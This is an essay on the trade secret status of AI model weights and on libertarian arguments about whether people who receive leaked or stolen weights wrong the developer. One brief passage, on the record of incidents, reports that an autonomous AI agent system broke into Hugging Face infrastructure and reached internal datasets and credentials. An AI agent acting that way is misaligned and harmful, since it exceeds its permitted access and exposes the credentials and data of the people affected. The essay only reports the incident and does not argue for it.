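# Trade Secrecy and the Moral Status of Leaked or Stolen AI Model Weights

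## What model weights are and how the law treats them as secrets

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model. Most leading AI companies keep their weights secret and instead sell access to models running on the companies' servers. Trade secret law protects the weights much as it protects a manufacturer's process or a list of customers. Some libertarians think it protects too much. They argue that nobody can own information, so a secret binds only the people who agreed to keep it, and a stranger who ends up with a copy of the weights may owe the company nothing.

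### The file

To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer by layer in a fixed order, to produce a probability for each possible next piece of text. It picks a piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. RAND, an American research institute, defined weights in 2024 as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes them as arrays of numbers, often billions of them, which do nothing until separate inference software carries out the operations. Anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, though a very small discrepancy sometimes stops the model from working properly.

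To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly so that they would have given a better prediction. Repeating this enough times produces a working model. According to *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might handle AI threats, the weights deserve special protection because they combine costly investments in computing, data collection and processing, and better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

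Copying a trained model's weights costs almost nothing. At 2 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Rounding each weight to 4 bits (half a byte) shrinks the file to 0.5 terabytes, at some loss of quality. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, the larger file takes about four and a half hours to send and the smaller one a little over an hour. Running the model costs more than copying it, because the chips need enough memory to hold the weights, but someone who can rent such chips avoids the cost of training. *AI Emergency Preparedness* estimates that in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost.

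Copying the weights also leaves the original where it was. A car thief deprives the owner of the car, but a developer whose weights are copied still has the file on its servers, and its customers notice nothing. The developer loses its position as the only one able to run the model, along with any income that depended on that. This loss may be enormous, but the libertarian argument depends on whether the developer owned any of what it lost.

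### Trade secret law

Five characters illustrate how the law works. A *developer* is a company that has trained a model and keeps its weights secret. An *engineer* employed by the developer signed a confidentiality agreement on joining and has access to the weights for work. An *intruder* has never dealt with the developer and breaks into its network. A *rival* company wants the weights and is willing to ask or pay the engineer for them. A *downloader* finds a copy that someone else has posted on a file-sharing site.

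The U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) sets the federal rule that nearly any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, however it is stored, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value, actual or potential, because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

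Weights meet the condition about value as squarely as anything could. Anyone with the file and the hardware could sell the same service as the developer without having to recover the cost of training, so the file is worth most to the developer while nobody else has it. (A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, making what the industry calls an open-weight model, has no secret left in them to protect.)

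Whether the measures were reasonable depends more on the case. In Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), Camilla Hrdy, a scholar of trade secret law, answers "potentially" for weights and observes that companies already treat them as secrets. OpenAI, for example, has released the weights of its open model and held back those of its others. Hrdy writes that courts give a lot of credit to practical precautions such as passwords and to terms of use that restrict customers. Some courts have been less favorable to software firms whose supposed secret was visible to any user, and Hrdy doubts that a company has taken reasonable precautions over information that users can get from a chatbot with a few simple prompts. The claim is stronger for weights, since an ordinary customer sees only the model's answers. The law also does not require precautions to succeed, so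 a developer whose weights are stolen can still have taken reasonable ones.

The legal wrong is *misappropriation*, which covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret. These acts are usually unlawful because someone along the chain used improper means. Under the U.S. Code, improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing another person to breach one. The engineer who posts the weights is therefore liable for breaching a duty, and the intruder for espionage. The rival induced a breach, even though it never touched the developer's systems, and if it paid, it may be guilty of bribery too.

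A person who acquires or uses leaked weights is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that the file came to them through somebody's improper means. Finding the file on a piracy site, labelled with the name of a famous unreleased model, is reason enough. Someone who downloads the same weights under an innocent name, from a site full of legitimate open-weight models, may have no reason to suspect they were stolen, and becomes liable only for what they do after finding out. Someone who receives a secret by accident, such as through a misaddressed email, is liable only if they learned of the mistake before materially changing their position, for example by building a business on the information. None of these rules requires the downloader to have promised the developer anything.

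Under the same definitions, it is lawful to learn a secret by reverse engineering, which means working it out from the product, or by independent derivation, which means reaching it through one's own work. Both apply oddly to weights. A rival chemist can arrive at the same formula, but a second developer won't arrive at the same trillion numbers, because training starts from random values and each developer's data and settings differ. The second developer can at most train an equally good model, so anyone who has an identical file almost certainly has a copy.

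Reverse engineering is closer to real practice. A rival can send a closed model many questions, record the answers and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Henderson and Lemley give the example of Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers built from Meta's Llama weights and ChatGPT's answers to their queries. The rival gets a model that behaves somewhat like the original, but does not get the original's weights. Several leading developers forbid distillation in their terms of use, so a customer who does it may be in breach of contract, but it is a different act from copying the file.

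A developer can sue under the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*. The court may forbid further use or disclosure of the secret. It may also make the defendant pay for the developer's loss and hand over any unjust gain that the loss does not already cover, or set a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add up to twice the damages. In extraordinary circumstances, it may order officers to seize property without warning the person who has it, to stop the secret from spreading. Seizure is far more useful when the weights are on a drive in the engineer's desk than when thousands of people have already downloaded them.

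Criminal law also applies. The U.S. Code's section on economic espionage, which concerns secrets taken to benefit a foreign government, covers anyone who steals a secret or who copies, downloads, uploads or transmits one without authorisation. If the section covered only stealing, a defendant who copied model weights could argue that nothing was stolen because the developer still had them.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) has much the same structure. It protects information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. It prohibits copying electronic files without authorisation and disclosing a secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement. Liability extends to anyone who knew, or should have known, that they got the secret, directly or indirectly, from someone who was disclosing it unlawfully.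 There are exceptions for press freedom and for people who reveal misconduct to protect the public interest.

American law gives a trade secret an *owner*, whereas the directive gives it only a *holder*, the person lawfully in control of it. The directive's preamble also disclaims any exclusive right to the information, so others remain free to discover it for themselves. This difference bears on the libertarian dispute, because European legislators evidently believed that they could bind a stranger who knows of a theft without making information into property. A critic can answer that a right enforceable against everyone who knows of the theft amounts, at least in part, to ownership.

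### The doubt about copyright

Trade secrecy matters more for weights than for ordinary software because copyright, the usual alternative, may not apply. American copyright law requires a human author. The developer's staff choose the data, training method and settings, but an algorithm produces the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that developers probably have no copyright in them. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) is more cautious, and treats it as an open question whether the staff's choices are enough to make them authors. The paper also raises the possibility that the weights are in effect a compressed version of the training documents, in which case the copyrights held by the people who wrote those documents may extend to the weights.

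Developers assert copyright anyway. Anlatan, the company behind the story and image generator NovelAI, sent the code-hosting site GitHub a takedown notice about a user who was distributing Anlatan's model and development code. The notice is weak evidence that copyright protects the weights, because such notices often work without a court deciding whether the copyright exists, and this one also covered program code, where a copyright claim is much stronger.

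The doubt matters because a copyright holder can act against anyone who copies, while a company that has only a contract can act only against the people who dealt with it. As Henderson and Lemley explain, terms of service do not bind later recipients of the material, such as a competitor who finds a model's outputs where a user posted them online. Courts in some jurisdictions will not enforce a contractual ban on copying material that copyright leaves free, even against the person who signed. Trade secrecy avoids the problem of authorship because, as Hrdy notes, it does not require a human inventor. It is therefore probably the best legal claim a developer has against a stranger over the weights themselves.

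### The record so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. They name theft and leakage as two ways for closed weights to get out, but they define neither, and their statement covers only theft. That leaves room for episodes such as the spread of Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023, after the company had shared the weights with approved researchers. On the natural reading, a leak begins with someone who has permission to hold the weights, and a theft with someone who does not. The engineer, who has permission to handle the file but not to take it away, fits neither word well.

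The NovelAI case is harder to reconcile with the claim. Anlatan, NovelAI's developer, announced a breach of its code repositories in October 2022, and the model files listed in its takedown notice probably came from those repositories. If they did, an outsider has already taken a developer's weights, though the model generated images and was far smaller than a leading chatbot. The claim is safest when limited to the most capable general-purpose models.

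No later confirmed theft of such a model's weights appears to have become public by early December 2026, although people also use the word "theft" for other kinds of copying. In July 2026 the US government accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying an Anthropic model through distillation, and the headline of the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) calls this stealing. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covers similar allegations from October about the outputs of an OpenAI model. Even if true, these allegations would not amount to theft of weights, because distillation does not copy them.

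Unauthorised access to a model differs from taking its weights, because the intruder receives the model's answers but not necessarily the weights file. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of outsiders using its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview model through a vendor's systems, according to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*.

An incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, came closer to the intruder's case. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached internal datasets and credentials. According to MLex's *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, someone also downloaded private code and data from the site without authorisation. Someone therefore took secret files,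 but the incident is not a confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights.

The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never notice the theft, and one that does may keep quiet to avoid worrying investors and customers.

### Wronging the developer and acting badly

Legal liability does not settle whether the engineer, the intruder, the rival or the downloader has done anything morally wrong. An act *wrongs* the developer if it violates one of the developer's rights, but an act can also be bad for reasons unrelated to those rights.

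Murray Rothbard (1926–1995), an American economist who did much to shape modern libertarianism, insisted on this separation between rights and morality in *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982). He held that having a right to do something means that nobody may use force to stop you, even if doing it is immoral. For example, he thought it grossly immoral to spread lies about a neighbour, but he held that the liar violates no right, because a reputation consists of other people's beliefs, which the neighbour does not own.

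The same reasoning applies to weights. A downloader who owes the developer nothing might still act badly by passing a dangerous model to people who will misuse it, but the people wronged would be the victims of that misuse. An engineer who publishes weights to expose a danger may wrong the developer by breaking an agreement and still be justified overall. To show that the developer was wronged, one must therefore identify a right of the developer's that the act violated, because evidence that the act was greedy, harmful or illegal is not enough.

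Rothbard recognized only people's rights over their bodies and over property they had justly acquired, and he thought force could properly defend all of them. Many philosophers would add that breaking a promise wrongs the person it was made to, whether or not any court should enforce the promise. That addition matters more for the engineer, who signed an agreement, than for the intruder, who promised nothing.

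## The argument that secrets bind only those who agreed to keep them

The engineer agreed to keep the developer's weights secret, and the downloader never agreed to anything. On the contract-only account, this difference settles most of what the two of them owe the developer. A secret binds the people who promised to keep it, and everyone else has only to obey the ordinary rules against trespass, fraud and force. The argument has six steps:

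1. Property rights exist to settle conflicts over things that two people cannot both use at the same time.
2. Any number of people can use the same information at the same time, and none of them has less of it as a result.
3. So nobody owns information. People own their bodies and physical things, such as drives and chips.
4. A contract binds only the people who made it.
5. People may do what they like with their own property, as long as they break no agreement and do not invade anyone else's body or property.
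6. So an outsider who learns a secret without trespass or fraud may use it on their own equipment.

Steps 3 and 6 are conclusions, so anyone who thinks the downloader violates the developer's rights has to reject step 1, 2, 4 or 5.

Lawyers distinguish rights against everyone from rights against a particular party. A landowner's right to keep people off the land binds strangers who never agreed to it, while a lender's right to repayment binds only the borrower. If nobody owns information, the developer's right to secrecy can only be like the lender's. The developer could make every employee, supplier and customer sign a confidentiality agreement and still have no claim on a stranger who had not signed one.

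Libertarians disagree about step 3. *Natural Rights Libertarianism and IP* (2011) lists Lysander Spooner, Ayn Rand and Robert Nozick among the libertarian defenders of intellectual property. It adds that libertarian opinion has since turned against intellectual property, partly because of a 1990 essay by Tom Palmer.

### From Jefferson to Kinsella

In an August 1813 letter, excerpted in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, Jefferson wrote that an idea is something "an individual may exclusively possess as long as he keeps it to himself". Once it gets out, he argued, everyone has it, and those who receive it cannot get rid of it. The first person still has all of it, just as someone who lets another person light a candle from his own is not left in the dark.

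Only one of Jefferson's two arguments applies to model weights. Copying a file leaves the original intact. But his point that people cannot unlearn an idea doesn't apply, because nobody memorizes a trillion numbers, and a downloader can delete the file.

Jefferson was concerned with inventions that their makers had made public, and he treated exclusive rights in them as a policy that a country might adopt or refuse. In the same letter, he observed that countries without such monopolies produced as many useful devices as England, which had them. William Leggett, a newspaper editor of the next generation, applied similar reasoning to trade secrets. In *Democratick Editorials*, he wrote that a mechanic's process for making an article is the mechanic's property "so long as he keeps it secret", but that anybody may imitate it once the mechanic communicates it. Leggett's examples all involve people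 who reveal their own secrets, and do not cover secrets revealed by somebody else.

Benjamin Tucker, who edited the American anarchist periodical *Liberty*, had a more developed theory of secrecy. *Copyright and Patent in Benjamin Tucker's Periodical* (McElroy, 2010) reconstructs the debate over intellectual property that ran in *Liberty* from 1888 to 1891. Tucker argued that property exists because two people cannot use the same object, such as a chair, in the same way at once. He thought nobody would have conceived of owning an object if everyone had always been able to use it everywhere at the same time.

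Tucker held that people control their private ideas only because nobody can get at them without violating some other right, for instance by torture or by breaking into a house. An inventor who publishes gives up a power that had been "guarded by other rights", and never had a separate right to the idea. On this view, a developer has no separate right to secrecy, but the weights stay secret as long as people respect its ownership of its servers and its contracts with staff. Tucker told inventors, "You want your invention to yourself? Then keep it to yourself." He was happy for them to protect their ideas by contract, which McElroy compares to the way software companies license their programs.

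Some of Tucker's other arguments fit leaked weights badly because they assume that the owner chose to disclose. He compared an author who publishes to a man who scatters money in the street, and held that those who pick it up owe him nothing. People who find money scattered by a thief do not have that excuse for keeping it. Similarly, when the writer Victor Yarros argued that anyone who studies an invention on display takes on an obligation not to copy it, Tucker replied, "Were you compelled to parade your invention on the streets?" A developer that keeps its weights on locked servers has not put them on display. To excuse the downloader, Tucker has to rely on the argument about chairs.

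*Individual Liberty*, a collection of Tucker's writings, includes his 1888 attack on the economist Henry George, who rejected patents but defended copyright. Tucker had just printed George's words on paper that Tucker owned. He argued that each man owned his own paper, but neither owned the combination of words. By the same reasoning, the developer and the downloader each own their drives, but nobody owns the sequence of numbers stored on them.

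Tucker reasoned that an author only discovers a combination of words, which somebody else might have found. Yarros objected that no two people had ever independently written the same ten-line paragraph. Tucker answered that letters thrown into the air often enough would eventually spell out *Hamlet*, and that rights should not depend on probabilities. The idea that somebody else might have found the same combination is hard to take seriously for a trillion numbers produced from random starting values. But the contract-only account does not depend on it, because step 2 is about how many people can use the numbers and would hold even if only one company could ever have found them.

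Palmer, an American libertarian scholar, took up the argument a century later. Palmer (1990), in *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?*, discusses rights over what he calls ideal objects, patterns such as a text or a design as opposed to the physical things that embody them. Kinsella (2001), in *Against Intellectual Property*, quotes a related article in which Palmer argues that every producer has to pay to keep out people who don't pay. Cinemas pay for walls and ushers. Drive-in cinemas bought a speaker for each car, so that people peering over the fence saw the film without the sound. Palmer saw no reason for the state to take over this cost for some goods and not others. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers, and never hands over the file, also keeps out people who don't pay at its own expense.

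Stephan Kinsella, an American lawyer, stated this account most fully. He argues that taking a lawnmower would not be theft if its owner could instantly replace it, because the owner would still have a lawnmower. He says ideas are already like this. If one person thinks of a better way to harvest cotton and another copies it, the first still has both the technique and the cotton.

Kinsella adds that a right over a pattern amounts to a right over other people's belongings. An author with a copyright can forbid you to put certain words on your own paper with your own ink. A developer that owned its weights could likewise forbid strangers to store certain numbers on their own drives. He thinks this takes partial ownership of a drive from its owner and gives it to a developer that never bought the drive.

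Kinsella (2025), in a passage from *The Problem with Intellectual Property* reproduced on the website C4SIF, gives an example closer to leaked weights. A bookseller makes every buyer of a book promise not to copy it, and one buyer breaks the promise and uploads a copy. Kinsella argues that strangers may download the file and even sell printed copies, because they have no contract with anyone involved and need nobody's permission to use information.

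### Why trade secrets are easier to justify than patents

Palmer and Kinsella reject patents and copyright but object less to trade secrets, which Kinsella (2013) calls less problematic in *The Case Against Intellectual Property*. Their reason is that a patent binds people who have done nothing to the inventor. Someone who works out the same device alone still infringes it. No contract could produce that result, so the state has to create a new right against everyone.

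Much of trade secret law does not depend on such a right. According to Kinsella, Palmer argues that trade secrets are legitimate because they emerge from the kinds of rights the common law already recognised. Kinsella gives the example of an employee who knows a company's secret soft-drink formula, has promised not to reveal it, and moves to a competitor. A court may order the employee to keep quiet and pay damages because of that promise. The law leaves other companies free to invent the same drink.

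This argument defends only part of trade secret law. Kinsella finds even the order against the competitor questionable, and would allow it only where the competitor acted as the employee's accomplice. The U.S. Code goes well beyond that, making downloaders liable if they had reason to know the weights were stolen, even if they never promised anything.

### The oil under Jed's land

Kinsella tests the account with a story. A farmer called Jed discovers oil under his land and plans to buy up his neighbours' land cheaply before they find out. A nosy neighbour, Cooter, notices Jed's suspiciously good mood, sneaks onto his land at night and learns about the oil. The next morning Cooter tells everyone at the barbershop, and one of the men there phones his nephew, a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*. Soon the whole district knows, the neighbours ask exorbitant prices, and Jed's plan fails.

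Kinsella grants that Cooter is liable for trespass and for the harm it caused. But the neighbours own their land and may ask whatever price they like for it. Nobody may make them sell at the price they would have accepted had they not known about the oil. Kinsella thinks the opposite view would have absurd results, since even surveyors mapping the region's oil deposits would have to leave out what they had heard until Jed gave them permission.

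In the weights case, Jed is the developer and Cooter is the intruder. The men at the barbershop and the reporter correspond to people who repost the file or tell others where to find it. The neighbours are the downloaders, who use the file on their own machines. The surveyors resemble researchers who study the leaked model and publish what they find. The story has no counterpart to the engineer, because nobody in it promised Jed anything, though a driller whom Jed had sworn to silence would be one. It also has no counterpart to the rival, which would require one of the neighbours to pay Cooter to go and look.

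Kinsella's verdict on the neighbours seems right, but partly for reasons that don't apply to model weights. The news was about the neighbours' own land, and they used it to set their price. Jed's plan also depended on their not knowing what they were selling, so it is hard to feel sorry for him. A developer selling access to a model is not trying to buy anything cheaply from people who don't know what it's worth.

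Suppose instead that Jed has spent years and a fortune on test drilling, and has drawn a map showing how to reach oil anywhere in the region. Cooter breaks in and photographs the map. A distant oil company gets the photograph and uses it to drill on land it bought long ago. Kinsella's reasoning gives the same answer as before, since the company owns its land and has no contract with Jed. But it is no longer obvious that Jed has no complaint, especially if the company knew where the photograph came from. Someone who already accepts the six steps can accept this result too, but anyone persuaded of them by the original story should probably be less confident.

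Leaked weights also differ from the secrets in Kinsella's examples, because a downloader can obey an order to delete a file without forgetting or pretending anything. Kinsella asks whether anyone may force the neighbours to pretend they don't know about the oil, and makes a similar point about a driver who has learned how to improve a carburettor. It does seem oppressive to forbid people to act on what is in their heads. J. B. Robinson, another contributor to *Liberty*, went so far as to argue that an idea is part of the person who has it, so that owning an idea in someone else's mind would be a form of slavery. These arguments don't help the downloader much, so the case for the downloader has to rest on the claim that nobody can own something that everybody can use at once.

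### Whether a leak destroys something scarce

Information may not be scarce, but being the only one who has it is, because two companies can run the same model but only one can be the sole company able to run it. So even if property rights are only for scarce things, a leak seems to destroy something scarce.

The economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Kinsella cites with approval, concedes much of this. Mises wrote that recipes are usually free goods, because using them never wears them out, but that they can become economic goods if someone restricts their use, whether by patent or by secrecy. By that standard, secret weights are an economic good until a widespread leak makes them a free one, apart from the cost of the hardware.

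Kinsella's usual answer to claims about scarce ideas comes from the legal scholar Boudewijn Bouckaert, who distinguishes natural scarcity, which is conceivable without human institutions or contracts, from artificial scarcity, which such arrangements create. Artificial scarcity cannot justify the law that produces it, because the argument would be circular. This reasoning works well against patents but less well against secrets, because a hermit who tells nobody a recipe has made it scarce without help from the law. Once the recipe is out, though, only a law could make it scarce again. The hermit example therefore supports a claim against the engineer and the intruder, who end the developer's exclusive position, more strongly than one against someone who downloads the file after ten thousand others have.

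Kinsella has a better reply, taken from the libertarian philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe, that people have a right to the physical integrity of their property but not to its value. I would damage your property if I smashed your oven, but not if I opened a better bakery across the street, even if that made your oven worthless. The oven's value depends on what other people choose to buy and sell, and you do not own their choices. Rothbard argues the same way about reputation, which consists of other people's beliefs.

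The objection fails because being the only baker in the village is also a scarce position, and a second baker destroys it. If that were enough to violate a right, every new competitor would be a thief. The developer therefore cannot show that someone has wronged it merely by showing that it is no longer the only one able to run the model. A second developer that trained an equally good model might do it just as much financial damage, and few people would call that theft.

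But this reply explains what comes with owning a physical thing such as an oven, which doesn't show that nobody can own information. Someone who thinks the developer owns the weights themselves objects to the copying itself, and would object even if the developer had lost nothing from it. Kinsella has to go back to step 1 to answer that objection.

The reply also does not rule out a narrower right, which protects the developer's position only against certain ways of losing it. The second baker in the example did not break into the first one's kitchen to photograph the recipes. Trade secret law gives roughly this narrower protection. It lets competitors study the product or do their own research, so it does not guarantee that a secret will keep its value. Kinsella can say that breaking in and breaking promises are already wrong, without any special right to secrecy. That is true of the people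 who do those things, but it leaves open whether someone who knowingly takes advantage of a break-in also violates a right. The difference between integrity and value cannot settle that question.

### Whether property is only for settling conflicts

Most of the argument now rests on step 1, which is not obviously true. Palmer observes that people defend private property in many ways at once, and that we can be more confident in a conclusion when several plausible arguments support it. If he is right, another argument for property might apply to information even if one does not. David Kelley, a philosopher who follows Rand, replied to Kinsella that property is based on creating things of value. On Kelley's view, scarcity matters when people claim natural resources such as land, but someone who creates a new product owns it because they created it.

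Kinsella answers with the example of a sword. If I forge it from my own metal, I own it because I already owned the metal, but if I forge it from yours, I don't own it, however much work I put in. He concludes that creation is neither necessary nor sufficient for ownership. The second case does show that creating something from other people's materials is not enough to own it. But it doesn't show that creating something from your own materials gives you no more than you had before, which is what Kelley and Kinsella disagree about. The developer's situation is the disputed one, because it used its own chips and paid its own staff.

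The example also raises a different problem for developers, who trained their models on an enormous number of documents that other people wrote. If information can be property, those documents may be property too, and a developer that claims to own its weights may have made them partly from other people's property. Kinsella's view avoids that problem, but it requires the developer to give up its claim to own the weights.

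Kinsella's point about other people's drives adds less than it appears to. A right over weights would limit what downloaders may do with their own machines, but all property rights limit what people may do with their belongings. I may not drive my car across your lawn, for example. He accepts that limit because my car would cross a physical boundary. Step 1 was supposed to settle whether anything other than a physical boundary can set a limit.

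### Kinsella's exception

Even Kinsella does not think people may use information however they got it. After the oil story he writes that people are free to act on what they know, unless they got the knowledge "illicitly" or by breaking a contract. A little later he allows restrictions on people who acquired information by violating the "information-holder's rights". (Like the European directive, he speaks of a holder and avoids calling anyone the owner.)

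This exception makes the account depend on trespass as well as contract. The intruder promised the developer nothing but still falls under the exception, because breaking into a network violates the developer's rights over its own machines. Fraud would count too, such as posing as a technician to get a password. The exception must concern only what the acquirer personally did, because Kinsella lets the neighbours act on what they learned about the oil even though they learned it only through Cooter's trespass. A downloader who merely finds the file is in the same position as the neighbours, and it makes no difference in the story whether they know how Cooter found out.

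Kinsella does not explain why trespassing should limit how the trespasser may later use what he learned. If nobody owns information, one might expect Cooter to pay for walking on the grass and then be free to use the information like everyone else. The most natural explanation is that people who violate a right must repair the harm they caused and not add to it. The restriction would then bind only the wrongdoer, not others who later get the information.

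This also explains how Cooter can owe Jed for a spoiled bargain even though Jed had no right to it. If you break my arm, you may have to pay for the wages I lose, although a competitor who took my job by doing it better would owe me nothing. Similarly, an intruder may owe the developer for far more than the use of a server, even if nobody owns the weights.

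## What an employee who leaks weights owes the developer

On the contract-only account, the engineer is the clearest wrongdoer because they promised to keep the weights secret. But several libertarians who defend that account also hold an unusual theory of contract, under which courts may not enforce a bare promise of secrecy. On their theory, an engineer could publish a leading model's weights and owe the developer no damages, unless the confidentiality agreement takes a particular form.

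### Contracts as transfers of ownership

Lawyers usually treat a contract as a promise that courts will enforce. Williamson Evers, in a 1977 article, and Rothbard, in *The Ethics of Liberty*, proposed instead that a contract transfers ownership of something. Kinsella (2024) defends a version of their view in *The Title-Transfer Theory of Contract*.

The argument starts from ownership. If I own a car, I may keep other people out of it, so I may also lend it or give it to you. I can do either now or on a condition, such as your paying me $10,000 on Friday. Once you pay, the car is yours, and if I refuse to hand it over, you can recover it as you would from any thief, without appealing to a separate duty to keep promises.

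In *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts*, a chapter republished online by Mises Daily, Rothbard argues that people can give away property, such as a house, but not control of their own minds and bodies, even if they want to. Someone who agrees to serve a company for life may therefore quit. The company can take back any money it paid in advance, because it paid on condition that the person would serve, but it has no claim for its disappointed expectations.

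Rothbard's closest example to the engineer's case is a film actor who agrees to appear at a theatre and then stays away. He argued that nobody may force the actor to perform, and that the theatre cannot even recover what it spent on publicity, because the actor has taken nothing that belongs to it. He thought the owners had trusted the actor too much. A promise to keep weights secret is also a promise about one's own future conduct, so by the same reasoning the law may not use force to uphold it. Rothbard allowed that breaking such promises may be immoral.

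The theatre can protect itself with a performance bond. The actor signs a statement transferring a named sum to the owners if he fails to appear. A court may enforce this because money, unlike control over one's body, can be transferred. Drawing on the legal historian A.W.B. Simpson, Rothbard writes that such bonds were the rule in medieval and early modern times, usually for twice what the person owed. English courts then began to excuse debtors from the penalties, and by the 1670s they were awarding reasonable damages instead. Rothbard thought this was a mistake. A developer today can sue an engineer for whatever loss a leak caused, but under Rothbard's theory it could claim only what the engineer had agreed in advance to hand over.

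### What a bond would recover

Suppose the engineer has agreed to transfer $5 million to the developer if the engineer ever discloses the weights. The engineer owns $2 million and leaks weights that cost $1 billion to develop. The developer collects $2 million, or 0.2 percent of what it spent. Kinsella suggests adding a backup clause to such agreements that transfers the rest as the debtor acquires it. If the engineer then paid $150,000 a year, paying the remaining $3 million would take 20 years, and the developer would have recovered 0.5 percent of its cost, ignoring interest.

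A larger bond wouldn't help, since an engineer who agreed to pay $1 billion would still have only $2 million. Ordinary damages are also limited by what the engineer has, so the shortfall is a weak objection to title-transfer theory in particular. But the theory gives the developer little besides a claim to money, whereas under existing law a court can also order the engineer to stay silent or send the engineer to prison.

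The developer could do somewhat better by withholding, say, $5 million of the engineer's pay for ten years and releasing it only if the engineer leaked nothing. It could also require the engineer to take out insurance. If one such engineer in 10,000 leaked in a given year, a policy covering the full $1 billion would cost at least $100,000 a year for each engineer, and the developer would probably have to raise wages to cover it. The insurance would compensate the developer but do little to deter the engineer, who would lose no more than before unless the insurer could recover its payout.

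### Whether a court may order silence

In 2001 Kinsella defended a court order requiring an employee who knows a drink formula to stay silent. That defence is hard to reconcile with his theory of contract. As he now describes it, a contract only transfers ownership and so cannot be broken, and an order to stay silent does not transfer anything.

Kinsella defends the theory partly by arguing that existing law already works this way. Courts usually award money rather than force people to do what they promised, so he concludes that every contractual duty is a duty to hand something over. But this argument only covers promises to act. Kinsella also lists promises not to act, such as a promise not to work for a competitor, and courts enforce some of those directly. For example, the U.S. Code expressly allows courts to order people not to disclose trade secrets.

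Rothbard was more consistent. He considered an engineer who signs up with the oil company ARAMCO for five years, leaves early, and finds that the courts will not let him work for a similar employer until the five years are up. Rothbard called this "only one step removed from direct compulsory slavery". An order to keep weights secret is far less oppressive, because the engineer can still work anywhere. But his objection was to enforcing any mere promise about a person's own conduct, and a light burden doesn't escape it. (Rothbard did call a confidant who tells a thief, but on the separate ground that someone who confides a secret can keep back the right to repeat it.)

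Kinsella could still justify part of the injunction through property rights. He describes a loan for remodelling a restaurant, under which the money becomes the lender's again the moment the borrower tries to gamble with it. A confidentiality agreement could similarly transfer ownership of any drive the engineer owns to the developer as soon as the engineer copies the weights onto it. If the developer found out in time, a court could order the engineer to hand over the drive. The clause would not cover storage the engineer rents or a copy a stranger already has. Kinsella can defend that much of his 2001 position, but to keep the rest he would have to accept that some promises bind people directly.

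### Whether failing to pay is theft

Rothbard argued that a contract is enforceable only if failing to fulfil it amounts to an "implicit theft". In *Contract Theory, Title Transfer, and Libertarianism*, Dominiak and Fegley (2022) ask what someone who breaks a contract is supposed to have stolen. When an engineer leaks weights, the stolen property could be either the wages the developer has already paid or the $5 million the engineer has not paid.

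Evers's account suggests that the engineer owes the $5 million. He held that a debtor owns the money until it falls due, after which it belongs to the creditor and the debtor is wrongly keeping it. In an earlier book, Rothbard had said that goods bought on credit remain the creditor's until the debtor pays. By Rothbard's reasoning, the developer would still own the engineer's wages for as long as the engineer could leak the weights, including wages already spent years ago.

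Dominiak and Fegley conclude that the theory fails on either reading, because merely failing to pay on a future date never violates the creditor's property rights. If a contract is enforceable only when breaking it violates property rights, then no agreement about the future would be enforceable, including ordinary loans and the engineer's bond.

Kinsella's 2024 paper drops the idea of implicit theft, because an engineer who doesn't have $3 million cannot be stealing it. Rothbard had to treat people who could not pay as thieves, and he conceded that imprisoning them was justified in principle, although he thought it disproportionate. On Kinsella's version, courts may enforce the bond simply because owners may transfer their property on whatever conditions they like. An engineer who has the $2 million when it falls due and refuses to hand it over commits ordinary theft.

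This deals with the objection about theft, but it doesn't explain why the engineer cannot cancel the bond before leaking anything. If Evers is right, the money is still entirely the engineer's at that point, and the engineer could even spend all of it the day before the leak. Rothbard held that a promise to give someone $10,000 in a year is unenforceable but an agreement now to transfer $10,000 in a year is enforceable, and he denied that this distinction was wordplay. But in both cases the giver keeps the money for the year. The only difference seems to be that the second giver meant to be bound.

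The theory is more convincing for particular things that already exist. An engineer could sign over a house today, on condition that it passes to the developer if the engineer leaks the weights. It is much less clear how anyone can give away money today that they may earn in ten years.

### Consent and promising

Randy Barnett, an American legal scholar, raises this objection to the whole theory. In a 2024 email that Kinsella quotes, Barnett says that "title transfer" begs the question because it doesn't explain which commitments to transfer something are enforceable. Barnett's own answer is based on consent, with people bound when they show an intention to be legally bound. In his paper, Kinsella replies only that he disagrees.

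On Barnett's theory, the engineer who signs an ordinary confidentiality agreement is liable for breaking it, even if the agreement names no sum, because a court can assess the developer's loss afterwards. Barnett allows only damages when someone refuses to perform a personal service. But keeping a secret requires no labour, so his theory may support a court order to stay silent more easily than Rothbard's does.

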